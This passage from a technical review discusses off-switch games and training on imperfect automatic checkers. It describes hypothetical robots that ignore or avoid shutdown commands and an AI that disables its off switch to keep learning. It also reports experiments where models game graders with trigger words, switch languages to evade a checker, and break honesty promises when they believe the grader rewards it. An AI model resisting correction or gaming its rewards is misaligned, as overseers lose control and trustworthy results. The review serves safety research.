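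Neth also distinguishes a robot that defers, which must accept the person's answer, from one that learns from the answer but can still choose what to do. In the earlier example, if the robot assumes a 10 percent error rate and the person says "no", it concludes that the action is equally likely to be good or bad. The action's expected value is then 2.5, so a robot that is free to choose would go ahead anyway. With the true error rate of 1 percent, the expected value would be −3.75 and the robot would stop. Neth points out that the game was supposed to spare designers from writing down the right reward function. Once people can mislead the robot, designers need the right prior instead, which is presumably just as hard to write.

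If the robot has no uncertainty, it never gains from deferring to a fallible person. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, prove this for a robot that learns what a person wants from their choices. They ran 1,000 simulations in which the robot saw 30 noisy choices before deciding whether to act, defer or do nothing. A robot that kept only its best estimate of the person's preferences never deferred, while robots that also tracked their uncertainty sometimes did. The proof assumes that the robot starts with the correct prior, which Benavoli and colleagues say is unlikely in practice.

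### When no command can change the robot's mind

The robot's prior might assign zero probability to the action being harmful. Bayes' rule can't raise a probability of zero, so each time the person says "no", the robot concludes that the person has made a mistake. If the prior probability of harm had been 0.1 percent, four independent refusals would have been enough to stop a robot that assumes the person errs 10 percent of the time.

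*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a programming error can have the same effect. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the broader framework behind the off-switch game, in which a robot tries to maximise a person's reward without knowing what it is. In Carey's example, a safe action earns 1, while a risky one earns 2 or −50 with equal probability. Only the person knows which, and the robot correctly assumes the person's orders are almost always right.

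In 10 percent of cases, however, a programmer has made a sign error, and the robot assigns +54 to the outcome worth −50. The faulty robot prefers the risky action under both hypotheses, whatever it learns from the person's orders. It loses 50 points in 5 percent of all cases, which lowers the average reward by 2.5 points. No outcome earns more than 2, so the expected reward can't be positive no matter what the person does. Carey then tries several kinds of off switch.

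| Design | What the faulty robot does | Can the person expect a positive reward? |
|---|---|---|
| The robot treats a shutdown command as evidence | Ignores it | No |
| The robot's code forces it to obey a shutdown command | Shuts down | Yes, 0.9 |
| Forced to obey, but the robot can avoid the situation where the command works | Avoids it | No |
| As above, with a large reward for shutting down | Shuts down, but so does a robot without the error | No, 0 |
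| As above, but shutting down earns what the robot expected from carrying on | Shuts down if avoiding the switch costs it a little, and avoids the switch if that gains it a little | Only if avoiding the switch has a cost |

The theorems about deferring don't apply here because they assume that the robot's beliefs are sound. Carey says that a wrong prior would cause the same failure, and that a wrong discount rate can cause related ones. The examples are constructed and don't show how often such errors would occur. But designers want an off switch in case something else goes wrong, so the switch should still work when that happens.

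Carey therefore recommends a small, separate shutdown module that engineers can verify on its own and that overrides the robot's decisions. The robot must also have no incentive to remove or avoid the module, even if its reward function, prior or list of available actions is wrong. The last three rows of the table show why this is difficult, although Carey thinks it is feasible within the CIRL framework.

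### Obedience and missing features

Complete obedience also has a drawback, since people sometimes give bad orders. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) compare a robot that always obeys with one that infers what a person wants from their orders and then acts on its own estimate. They prove that if the second robot's model is correct and it makes the best use of the evidence, it never does worse on average than the obedient one, and it does better if the person isn't perfectly rational. As it learns, it obeys less often, until it follows only the orders that are best.

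This advantage can disappear if the robot's model leaves out something the person cares about. If a cleaning robot's model includes dirt but not noise, the robot would treat an order not to vacuum at night as a mistake. In simulations with ten possible actions in each round, robots whose models lacked relevant features obeyed less than they should have, and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots whose models included irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary but still did better than the robot that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving the model too many features rather than too few.

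A wrong estimate of the person's rationality does less damage. If the robot uses maximum likelihood, meaning it chooses the preferences that make the observed orders most probable, the error only rescales the inferred preferences, as it does with demonstrations. A Bayesian robot also weighs the orders against its prior, so the same error can change what it does.

Milli and colleagues use another property of maximum likelihood to test for missing features. After a single order, a maximum-likelihood robot will agree with the order as long as some set of preferences would make it the best choice. The test has three steps:

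1. The robot obeys the first ten orders.
2. For each one, it works out what it would have done if that had been the only order it had seen.
3. If it would have followed nearly all of them, it starts acting on its own estimate. Otherwise it keeps obeying.

To see why this works, suppose the robot's model includes only one feature, such as dirt. Of its ten actions, only the one that removes the most dirt and the one that removes the least could be best. An order based on something else would match one of these only about two times in ten, so the robot would soon detect that its model doesn't fit. In the simulations, the test increased the reward earned by robots with missing features and didn't reduce it for robots with a full set.

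The test for misspecification can detect only errors that make the person's orders look strange. Carey describes a robot that treats a good action and a bad one as the same action. The person always orders the good one, and the robot predicts this perfectly, so it passes the test. It then starts choosing for itself and performs the bad action every time. If the good action were shutting down, the robot would pass the test and then ignore every shutdown command.

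### Bypassing a person who makes no mistakes

Even if the person is perfectly rational and the robot's model is correct, the robot may have a reason not to ask. In the original game, the person knows everything relevant about the action. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an assistant has code for deleting some files. The person knows which version of the operating system is running, and the assistant knows which version the code was written for. All four combinations of versions are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

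| Operating system | Value of running old code | Value of running new code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person must decide without knowing which code it has. Their best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. The pair does better if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. The person then knows from the request that the code is new, and the average payoff rises to 1.75.

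The problem disappears if the assistant can tell the person everything it has seen, because it can then always defer without losing anything. But giving the person more information, but not all of it, can make the assistant defer less. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) studies a related case, in which only the person knows what they want and only the assistant knows how good its proposals are.

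A robot can also fail to respond because it misunderstands why the person is acting. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives an example in which a person and a robot take turns adding blocks to a structure that could become one of two shapes. For shape A, the next block has to go at the side. Shape B needs one block at the side and one on top, in either order. The person wants A, but the robot assumes that people place blocks as if they were working alone.

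If the person puts a block on top, the robot concludes that they want B. The robot assumes that a person who wants A always puts the block at the side, and that a person who wants B does so half the time. If it sees the block put at the side, its probability that they want A therefore rises from b to 2b/(1 + b), which is more than half only if b was above 1/3. If the robot was initially more than two-thirds sure of B, it builds B whatever the person does.

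Lazarski and Fernández Fisac propose that the robot should instead assume that people choose their moves to inform it. Under this assumption, someone who wanted B would have put the block on top, so a block at the side means A. They prove that the assumption resolves the uncertainty in one move for a certain class of games. But it carries the risk that Milli and Dragan identified in pedagogic robots. If someone who wants B puts the block at the side without meaning it as a signal, the robot builds A.

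### When the uncertainty runs out

Defenders of the approach reply that designers should give the robot a broad prior so that it never becomes certain of something false. Stuart Russell, who co-developed the off-switch game, argues this in an exchange with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of the approach, in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). Russell describes an AI that starts with a weak prior and gradually narrows it down while acting cautiously and asking permission. In his view, the AI could become completely certain of a very bad goal only if its designers had given every better goal a probability of zero.

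Yudkowsky's objection, known as the problem of fully updated deference, is that the AI would do better to avoid shutdown, learn everything it can about what people want, and then act on what it has learned. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had noted this possibility, since the off switch is the robot's only source of information in their game.

By the earlier numbers, deferring is worth 8.05 to the robot that assumes a 10 percent error rate. If it could disable the switch and watch the person make many independent choices first, it would almost certainly find out whether the action was good. This option is more attractive because it is worth nearly 9.0, and the robot would then have no reason to ask.

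This does no harm if the robot learns the truth. But if its prior excludes what people really want, more evidence makes it confident in the closest wrong answer, as in the shoe example in the first section. The 2022 article describes an AI that considers only three possibilities: people want the universe filled with red paperclips, blue paperclips or yellow staples. The AI would ask people for their favourite colour and then ignore their objections to the paperclips.

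Russell replies that a prior could leave out the true goal and still include one so close that people would get 99.9 percent of the possible benefit. Yudkowsky doubts that anyone knows how to write a prior that would end up this close. He adds that the AI can stop deferring once it expects that further evidence won't be worth gathering, even if it is still uncertain. If it can foresee reaching that point, it has a reason to resist shutdown now.

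According to the article, the disagreement depends on whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nobody can correct. The off-switch theorem doesn't rule this out, because it takes the robot's beliefs as given. A broader prior is less likely to leave out the truth, and Milli and colleagues' results with extra features support choosing a broader one when in doubt. But a broad prior can also leave several goals that no evidence can distinguish. The robot would then act on an average of them, and asking again wouldn't help.

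*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proposes an AI whose deference doesn't depend on uncertainty. Its five separate objectives are deferring to people, keeping the off switch accessible, telling the truth, limiting its side effects and doing its task. They are weighted so that no gain on the task can make up for a failure to defer. This removes the calculation that led the robot to override a person it expected to be wrong 10 percent of the time. But when the AI has to learn these objectives, the guarantee weakens in proportion to the errors in what it learns, so designers still need a good estimate of the size of those errors.

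## Automatic checkers with fixed error rates

Designers can measure a program's error rates more easily than a person's, because they can run the program on thousands of answers and examine its verdicts. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), such a program provides the feedback. A language model writes several responses to a problem, an automatic checker accepts each one (a reward of 1) or rejects it (a reward of 0), and training makes the accepted responses more likely. According to Gupta and Joshi, most open reasoning models now depend on this method. The checker may be:

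- an answer checker, which extracts the final answer and compares it with an answer key
- a test suite, which runs the program the model has written
- a judge, which is another language model that reads the response and decides whether it is correct

Automatic checkers make mistakes. An answer checker may reject "0.5" because the key says "1/2", a test suite may miss a bug, and a judge may accept a wrong response because it opens confidently.

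### Two error rates

The usual feedback model for a checker has only two numbers. The false-positive rate, FP, is the probability that the checker accepts a wrong response. The false-negative rate, FN, is the probability that it rejects a correct one. A correct response therefore earns 1 − FN on average and a wrong one earns FP. The difference is

J = (1 − FN) − FP = 1 − FP − FN.

A perfect checker has J = 1. If FP = 0.05 and FN = 0.30, correct responses receive an average reward of 0.70 and wrong ones 0.05. The gap between them is J = 0.65, about a third smaller than with a perfect checker.

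This model treats every error as random, so it ignores any effect of a response's wording, length or topic on the verdict.

*Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (Sumyk and Kosovan, 2026) reports that Wang, Liu and Li had worked out a more general version by 2020. Their reward confusion matrix lists the probability of each observed reward for each true reward, and a designer who knows the matrix can correct for the errors on average. With only two possible rewards, the matrix is 2×2 and its determinant is J.

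### The backward correction

If the true reward r is 0 or 1, the average observed reward is FP + J · r. Solving for r gives

corrected reward = (observed reward − FP)/J.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a "backward correction" that adjusts the checker's scores so that their averages match the true rewards. With a false positive rate of 0.05 and a false negative rate of 0.30, an accepted response scores (1 − 0.05)/(1 − 0.05 − 0.30) = 1.46 and a rejected one scores −0.05/0.65 = −0.08. The checker accepts 70 percent of correct responses, so these average 0.70 × 1.46 − 0.30 × 0.08 = 1. Wrong responses average 0.05 × 1.46 − 0.95 × 0.08 = 0. These averages are the true rewards, although the individual scores are still wrong.

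Suppose one phrasing makes the checker accept wrong answers 90 percent of the time. After the correction, a wrong answer with that phrasing earns an average reward of 0.90 × 1.46 − 0.10 × 0.08 = 1.31, which is more than an ordinary correct answer earns. It also earned more before the correction, by 0.90 to 0.70. The correction subtracts one constant from every reward and divides by another, positive constant, so it can't change which of two responses earns more on average, and here it widens the wrong answer's lead.

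This also limits how much the correction can do when the errors really are random. The correction widens every gap by the same factor, which has much the same effect as taking larger training steps. Egashira and colleagues describe it as effectively a change in learning rate. It can still matter if training also penalises the model for moving away from its starting point, because the errors shrink the reward and so make that penalty relatively stronger.

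Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training method, cancels the correction. It takes a group of responses to the same problem, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. If a checker accepts two responses out of eight, the accepted ones score 1.73 and the rejected ones −0.58. Replacing the rewards of 1 and 0 with the corrected values of 1.46 and −0.08 leaves both scores unchanged. Cai and colleagues therefore apply their corrections without dividing by the group's standard deviation.

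When J is small, the correction adds a lot of noise. For example, with FP = 0.4 and FN = 0.5, J is 0.1, so an accepted response scores 6 and a rejected one scores −4. Overestimating the error rates makes the assumed J too small, and the backward correction worked less well when Cai and colleagues did this deliberately in their tests.

Sumyk and Kosovan applied the same correction to agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing. An automatic judge used the final screenshot to classify each task as completed or not. The researchers estimated the judge's error rates on a separate third of their tasks, whose outcomes were known, and trained one agent for each operating system.

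| Benchmark | Before training | Raw verdicts | Corrected verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| macOS | 8.4% | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Windows | 33.1% | 35.7% | 44.2% |
| Linux | 28.3% | 41.8% | 43.2% |

The results include no measure of spread between runs, so the smallest gain may be due to chance. It is also puzzling that the gains were only 1.4 to 2 percentage points when one agent learned all three systems. The correction should help most in that setting, because it then gives more weight to the systems where the judge is less reliable.

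### The forward correction and appeals

The false-positive rate can be hard to estimate, so Cai and colleagues also propose a forward correction that needs only the false-negative rate, FN. It gives each accepted response a weight of FN and each rejected one a weight of FN − 1. Training makes responses with positive weights more likely and those with negative weights less likely. With FN = 0.30, the weights are 0.30 and −0.70. Correct responses then average 0.70 × 0.30 − 0.30 × 0.70 = 0, and wrong ones average 0.05 × 0.30 − 0.95 × 0.70 = −0.65. The gap between these averages, 0.65, is again J, so the expected update points in the same direction as with a perfect checker.

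Cai and colleagues estimate FN during training by having a small language model recheck a random 10 percent of the responses that a rule-based checker rejects. Suppose the rule-based checker accepts 400 of 1,000 responses and rejects 600. The small model rechecks 60 of the rejected responses and accepts 15, which suggests about 150 wrongful rejections in total. The estimated FN is then 150/(400 + 150), or 27 percent. A running average smooths the estimate from one training step to the next.

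The procedure assumes that every acceptance is right and that the small model, TinyV, overturns only wrongful rejections. If the rule-based checker made no mistakes but TinyV wrongly overturned 10 percent of the checker's rejections, the same calculation would give a false-negative rate of 13 percent. Gupta and Joshi note that TinyV's false-positive rate is unreported.

The next table gives the average percentage of problems solved at the first attempt across six mathematics benchmarks.

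| Training reward | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 20.3 | 25.2 | 45.2 | 12.6 |
| Rule-based checker | 31.6 | 41.1 | 50.8 | 15.9 |
| Language-model judge | 27.0 | 29.6 | 49.6 | 8.7 |
| Rule-based checker with appeals | 30.1 | 39.3 | 51.2 | 14.1 |
| Appeals and forward correction | 33.7 | 43.1 | 53.2 | 17.3 |

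The forward correction improved on the plain rule-based checker by 1.4 to 2.4 points. Appeals alone made three of the four models worse, and replacing the rules with a judge made all four worse. When each model had eight attempts at a problem, the correction no longer helped two of them.

It isn't clear that knowing FN caused the improvement. The forward weights are the observed reward minus a constant, here 0.70, and in theory subtracting a constant from every reward doesn't change the expected update. Cai and colleagues acknowledge this but say the constant matters in practice because batches are finite and training limits the size of each step. The two methods also differ when the checker rejects all eight responses in a group. The model learns nothing from that group under ordinary GRPO, because every reward equals the mean, while the forward correction gives each response −0.70 and pushes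 the model away from all eight. Results also barely changed when the researchers supplied wrong values of FN between 0.1 and 0.3. They present this as robustness, but it would also happen if the value of FN hardly mattered.

In a harder test, FP was 0.20 and FN was 0.05 or 0.45 depending on the format of the answer. Training without a correction lowered the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model's average from 20.3 to 17.6, while training with the backward and forward corrections raised it to 31.2 and 31.9. The corrections helped even though the errors depended on format as well as correctness. But no format gave the model an easy way to earn reward for wrong answers, so the test doesn't cover exploitable errors. Cai and colleagues say their corrections leave a bias when verdicts depend on superficial features of a response.

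### What J predicts

How much random error can training tolerate? Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive a simple answer for GRPO. Let p be the probability that the model answers a given problem wrongly, and σ the standard deviation of its observed rewards. Dividing by σ turns the gap between correct and wrong responses into J/σ. If the model has one way of being right and one way of being wrong, p changes at a rate of

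−η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²,

where η is the learning rate. Everything except J is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction:

- If J is positive, wrong answers die out, and noise only slows this down.
- If J is zero, the model drifts without improving.
- If J is negative, wrong answers take over.

The model must also get the problem right occasionally. If p is exactly 1, it never produces a correct answer for training to reinforce.

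To test this, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems and randomly flipped the test suite's verdicts. Each result is the average of five 1,410-step runs, measured on problems outside the training set.

| J | FP | FN | Problems solved | Change from start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.70 | 16.0% | +3.2 |
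| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0 | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.2% | −12.6 |

The direction changed where the theory predicted. The claim that noise affects only the speed of training has less support, because the noisy runs were still well behind when training stopped, and Rad and colleagues leave open whether those runs would have caught up. Rad and colleagues also turned off the penalty for moving away from the starting model. With that penalty, their theory predicts that training settles at a point that depends on J, so noise would also lower the final accuracy.

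At J = 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives. Rad and colleagues connect this to how fast errors disappear late in training, but their formulas predict the opposite, with faster late progress when FN is zero. The σ in the equation explains the result better. On a problem the model gets right 13 percent of the time, about the starting average, σ is 0.44 with only false positives and 0.19 with only false negatives. The equation therefore predicts that the model with only false negatives learns more than twice as fast at first.

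Other experiments suggest that J alone doesn't determine the outcome of training, even when errors are random. Gupta and Joshi describe tests by Lv and colleagues in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72 percent on a mathematics benchmark after training with rewards flipped for 40 percent of questions, compared with 76 percent without errors. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30 percent were flipped, although J was still 0.4.

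### Errors a model can learn to trigger

In the arithmetic experiments from the first section, Egashira and colleagues added many kinds of errors to a perfect checker. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps each on problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Before training, 21 percent of Qwen's answers and 16 percent of OLMo's were correct at the sampling settings used in training.

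| Error added to the checker | Qwen: correct answers after training | OLMo: correct answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts 20% of wrong answers at random | 84.0% | 89.7% |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects 20% of correct answers at random | 85.3% | 89.2% |
| Rejects 50% of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
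| Rejects answers that lack this marker | 85.1% | 84.6% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts answers within 100% of the right one | 66.9% | 50.8% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors, like systematic rejections, mostly delayed learning. But when the checker rejected half of OLMo's correct answers at random, OLMo was still 13.5 points behind after 500 steps. With "Certainly", the models put the word before their usual working and then stopped improving, as they did with near misses. With "python", they learned to write code they couldn't run, followed by an invented output.

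J doesn't predict this collapse. A checker that accepts anything containing "python" still accepts every correct answer, so FN is zero and J = 1 − FP can never be negative. The rule for random errors therefore implies that training should never have made the models worse. That rule treats all wrong answers alike, but here the accepted ones shared a feature that training could reinforce. As in the shower example from the theory of corrupted rewards, the error itself led the learner towards the cases where the feedback was false.

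To work out which triggers are dangerous, Egashira and colleagues measured each trigger's conditional advantage, which is the average score a perfect checker would give responses containing the trigger, relative to other responses to the same question. It is positive if the trigger tends to appear in correct answers. They then trained OLMo about 60 times, each time with a checker that accepted any response containing a particular three-word phrase.

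| Phrase | Responses containing it at the start | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

The phrase "to the result" appears in ordinary correct working, so rewarding it stops progress but doesn't reverse it. "Reason step by" comes from the prompt, and the model learned to repeat the prompt instead of answering. "Let me verify" was also associated with wrong answers, but it was so rare that it disappeared before training could reinforce it.

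The checker's initial error rate did not predict these outcomes well. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of near misses that the checker accepted, so that it accepted only those that were too high or only those that were too low. The checker then made fewer errors at the start, but the results were worse, especially for OLMo, probably because the errors now pushed every answer in the same direction. By contrast, a checker that rejected every answer in English began with a false-negative rate close to 1 but only delayed learning. Qwen got past it by switching to Chinese, and OLMo by adding repetitive words that made the language detector misidentify the language.

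An unreliable trigger does less harm. When "python" worked 80 percent of the time, training was much slower but didn't collapse completely, and at 50 percent the models didn't exploit it. The starting model also matters, since an instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training and so was unaffected by the error.

Egashira and colleagues also tried using the perfect checker for some training steps. Using it for one step in ten was enough to turn most plateaus into delays, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it for one step in two. Even then, the models usually kept using the trigger and learned to combine it with correct working. By that point the faulty checker accepted everything, so the models learned only from the steps with the perfect checker.

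The pattern held across three random seeds and in a 32-billion-parameter model. But the experiments used only one arithmetic task, with errors the researchers had designed, and real checkers can have several faults at once.

### Error rates of real checkers

Gupta and Joshi collected measurements of the checkers that researchers use in practice. These figures come from fixed sets of responses. A dash means the measurement covered only one kind of error.

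| Checker and test | FP | FN |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker, mathematics | 0% | 10.4% |
| Language-model judge, same problems | 33.6% | 16.2% |
| Reward model AceMath-7B-RM, correct and artificially corrupted answers | 2.0% | 39.2% |
| Rule-based checkers, general science | – | 42–65% |
| GPT-4o as judge, lone symbols or stock openings | 14.6% | – |
| Llama-3-70B as judge, lone symbols or stock openings | 80.6% | – |

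Rules that compare answers mostly err by rejecting correct answers, and judges mostly err by accepting wrong ones, though AceMath shows an exception. J would be 0.90 for the rule-based checker in the first row and 0.50 for the judge in the second. If all the errors were random, both would be good enough to learn from. The last two rows show why it is risky to assume that judges' errors are random. Some judges approve a response that contains only a colon, which any language model can produce. In one experiment with a vulnerable judge, 94 percent of the model's outputs became "Thought Process:".

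The results of rule-based checkers also depend heavily on their configuration. Four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers, tested on the same set of correct answers written in different ways, accepted between 54 and 95 percent of them.

Test suites miss bugs. On 28.5 percent of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of software problems, an automated attacker found a patch that was known to be wrong but passed the tests. Even a formal proof checker guarantees only that a proof establishes the formal statement, which may not express the problem its author had in mind.

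A model doesn't always learn to exploit a loophole, however. One study trained a model on Python tests that accepted some wrong programs. The reward rose by 8 points more than it should have, but accuracy on other problems was unaffected, and wrong programs didn't pass more often over 800 steps. The model apparently never found a reliable way to get them accepted.

A more accurate checker may also help less than expected. According to Gupta and Joshi, one trained checker was far more accurate than a standard rule-based one on fixed answers but improved the trained model by only 0.8 points. Closing known loopholes can help more. Fine-tuning a judge on the tokens that had fooled it prevented all eight collapses seen before, although a new search still found tokens that fooled the improved judge 9 to 31 percent of the time.

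### Wrong answers in the key

A checker can also work perfectly but compare responses with the wrong answer. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, dispute earlier reports that models learn almost as well from incorrect answer keys as from correct ones. They found that the incorrect keys used in those studies contained correct answers. After they removed the correct answers, models trained on wrong keys did 8 to 10 percent worse on mathematics than models trained on correct ones. Real annotation mistakes in a database-query task lowered accuracy by 5 to 12 percent.

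The wrong answers in the mathematics keys came from the model's own mistakes. Gupta and Joshi report that the forward correction failed on such keys even with the true error rates.

Suppose, for example, that the right answer to a question is 12, but the answer key lists 15. The model answers 12 half the time, 15 30 percent of the time, and something else the rest of the time. The checker rejects every correct answer, so FN is 1 on this question. It accepts three-fifths of the wrong ones, so FP is 0.6 and J is −0.6. If one question in ten is like this and the rest have correct keys, the overall rates are FN = 0.10 and FP = 0.06, and J is still high at 0.84. A correction based on the overall rates still rewards 15 on the faulty question, and only rechecking the key would reveal the mistake.

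Some gains from training may have little to do with the checker. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Shao and colleagues in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on a standard mathematics benchmark by 21 points, compared with 29 points for correct rewards. Random rewards have J = 0, so the model should not have improved. Researchers disagree about why it did. One explanation is that the model had seen the benchmark before, since it could reconstruct more than half of the problems from their opening parts. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44, including Cai and colleagues', used a Qwen model. Improvement on an old benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a checker was reliable.

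### Errors that change during training

A fixed correction can become wrong as the model improves. In one study in the survey, a judge without an answer key rejected 68 percent of wrong responses from weak models but only 17 percent of those from strong ones, so its FP was 0.32 for weak models and 0.83 for strong ones. If its FN were zero in both cases, a backward correction based on the weak-model FP would give the average wrong response from a strong model a score of (0.83 − 0.32)/0.68 = 0.75 instead of 0.

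That study compared different models and didn't train one against the judge. For checkers with an answer key, Gupta and Joshi treat a similar shift during training as a hypothesis. The evidence is stronger for rewards that don't use a key. In one run that rewarded a model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80 to 48 percent in 260 steps, while the average reward kept rising. Sumyk and Kosovan warn that the error rates of their screenshot judge may also change as the agent reaches new situations.

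### Learning what the grader wants

In the cases discussed so far, a model had to find a grader's error by chance before training could reinforce exploiting it. A model that has learned to work out what its grader rewards might not need to. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking and measures it by how much a model's behaviour changes when its beliefs about the grader change. Ordinary tests can't detect reward-seeking when the grader is right, because a reward-seeking model and one that follows its developers' intentions then behave identically.

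The researchers trained two copies of a model on invented documents, with opposite claims for each copy. In one set, the grader rewarded completing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty. In the other, the preferences were reversed. They put the claims into training documents because a model may not believe a claim it reads in a prompt, or may recognise that it is being tested.

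Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. The table shows how often versions of OpenAI's o3 broke the promise. These versions came from early and late in a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards completing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
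|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The effect of the belief grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Across 14 coding evaluations, the tendency to follow the grader's style preferences also rose during training, though not equally on every evaluation. Behaviour changed comparatively little during training when the documents set two other authorities, such as users and developers, against each other. Højmark and colleagues also tested a version of gpt-oss-120b trained to cheat on tests. It shifted towards the grader by an average of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original.

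This evidence comes from unfinished models with planted beliefs, so it doesn't show how often a released model acts this way. But it makes one of Egashira and colleagues' results less reassuring. They found that rare triggers associated with wrong answers disappeared on their own, but a reward-seeking model that learned of such a trigger from a document or the grader's code could start using it deliberately.

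### What to measure, on whose outputs, and when

Developers need to estimate a checker's false positive and false negative rates on responses from the model they are training, because its published accuracy was measured on other models' responses. They can have people or a slower, trusted checker grade a random sample of responses, then calculate the two rates separately. If the checker accepts 10 of 200 wrong responses, its false positive rate is about 5 percent, with a plausible range of roughly 3 to 9 percent.

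A random sample will usually miss rare loopholes. If a phrase that fools the checker appears in one wrong response in 100, a sample of 200 wrong responses will contain it only about twice. Developers should also try to fool the checker with empty responses, lone symbols and stock openings, and compare error rates across formats, phrases and types of question. They should re-examine the answer key too, particularly where the model keeps giving the same rejected answer.

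Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring the error rates at the start and end of training. The second measurement may come too late to prevent damage, because in Egashira and colleagues' experiment with near misses, the false positive rate was close to 100 percent after about a tenth of the run. Frequent small audits early on would be more useful. At each one, developers can compare the proportion of responses the checker accepts with the proportion that are correct. If the acceptance rate is rising and the proportion of correct responses isn't, they should pause training and read the wrongly accepted responses.

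The trusted grader shouldn't resemble the checker too closely. Gupta and Joshi describe a model that was trained against one judge and whose responses also fooled the stronger judge used for evaluation. Agreement among several judges is weak evidence that they are right if they share weaknesses.

Audits of the checker can't reveal whether a model behaves well only because it expects the grader to reward it. To find that out, developers would have to change what the model believes about the grader, as Højmark and colleagues did, and repeat the test on versions of the model from several points in training.

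## Several raters whose reliability is estimated from their disagreements

Auditing a checker requires a trusted grader, which designers don't always have. If several people or programs rate the same work, designers can still estimate each rater's reliability from how often the raters disagree. Dawid and Skene published the classic method in 1979. It assumes that all the raters are judging the same thing and make mistakes independently.

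### Three raters and no answer key

Suppose three housemates, Ana, Ben and Cleo, each say every evening whether the robot cleaned properly, and nobody knows the right answers. Each housemate has an accuracy p, which is the same on good evenings and bad ones. Ana and Ben agree when both are right or both are wrong, so if their errors are independent,

agreement = p_Ana · p_Ben + (1 − p_Ana)(1 − p_Ben).

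Rearranging this gives

2 × agreement − 1 = (2p_Ana − 1)(2p_Ben − 1).

A rater's skill is 2p − 1, where p is the probability that the rater is right. Skill is 1 for a rater who is always right, 0 for one who answers by tossing a coin, and −1 for one who is always wrong.

Ana agrees with Ben on 74 percent of evenings and with Cleo equally often, while Ben and Cleo agree on 68 percent. Ana's skill times Ben's is therefore 0.48, Ana's times Cleo's is 0.48, and Ben's times Cleo's is 0.36. Multiplying the two products that include Ana and dividing by the one that doesn't gives the square of Ana's skill, 0.48 × 0.48/0.36 = 0.64. Ana's skill is then 0.8, or an accuracy of 90 percent. Ben and Cleo each have a skill of 0.48/0.8 = 0.6, or an accuracy of 80 percent.

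But −0.8 is also a square root of 0.64. Accuracies of 10, 20 and 20 percent fit the agreements equally well, because three people who are usually wrong agree as often as three who are right at the same rates. More evenings of the same ratings would not show which set of accuracies is correct. Someone has to assume that most of the raters are honest, or find out the right answer for a few evenings.

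Dawid and Skene's method also works with more raters and more than two possible answers. It estimates the true answers together with a table for each rater, which gives the probability that the rater will choose each answer, given the true one (Kohli, 2026, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*). The algorithm uses its current guesses about the true answers to estimate the raters' error rates, then uses those error rates to improve its guesses, giving reliable raters more weight, and repeats. If it starts from the majority's answers, it assumes that most raters are honest.

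### Two raters with the same blind spot

Now suppose Ben and Cleo both judge the room from the doorway. Each is still right 80 percent of the time, but they miss the same dust under the sofa, so they agree on 90 percent of evenings. Both are right on 75 percent of evenings and both are wrong on 15 percent. Ana's errors are independent of theirs, so Ana still agrees with each of them 74 percent of the time.

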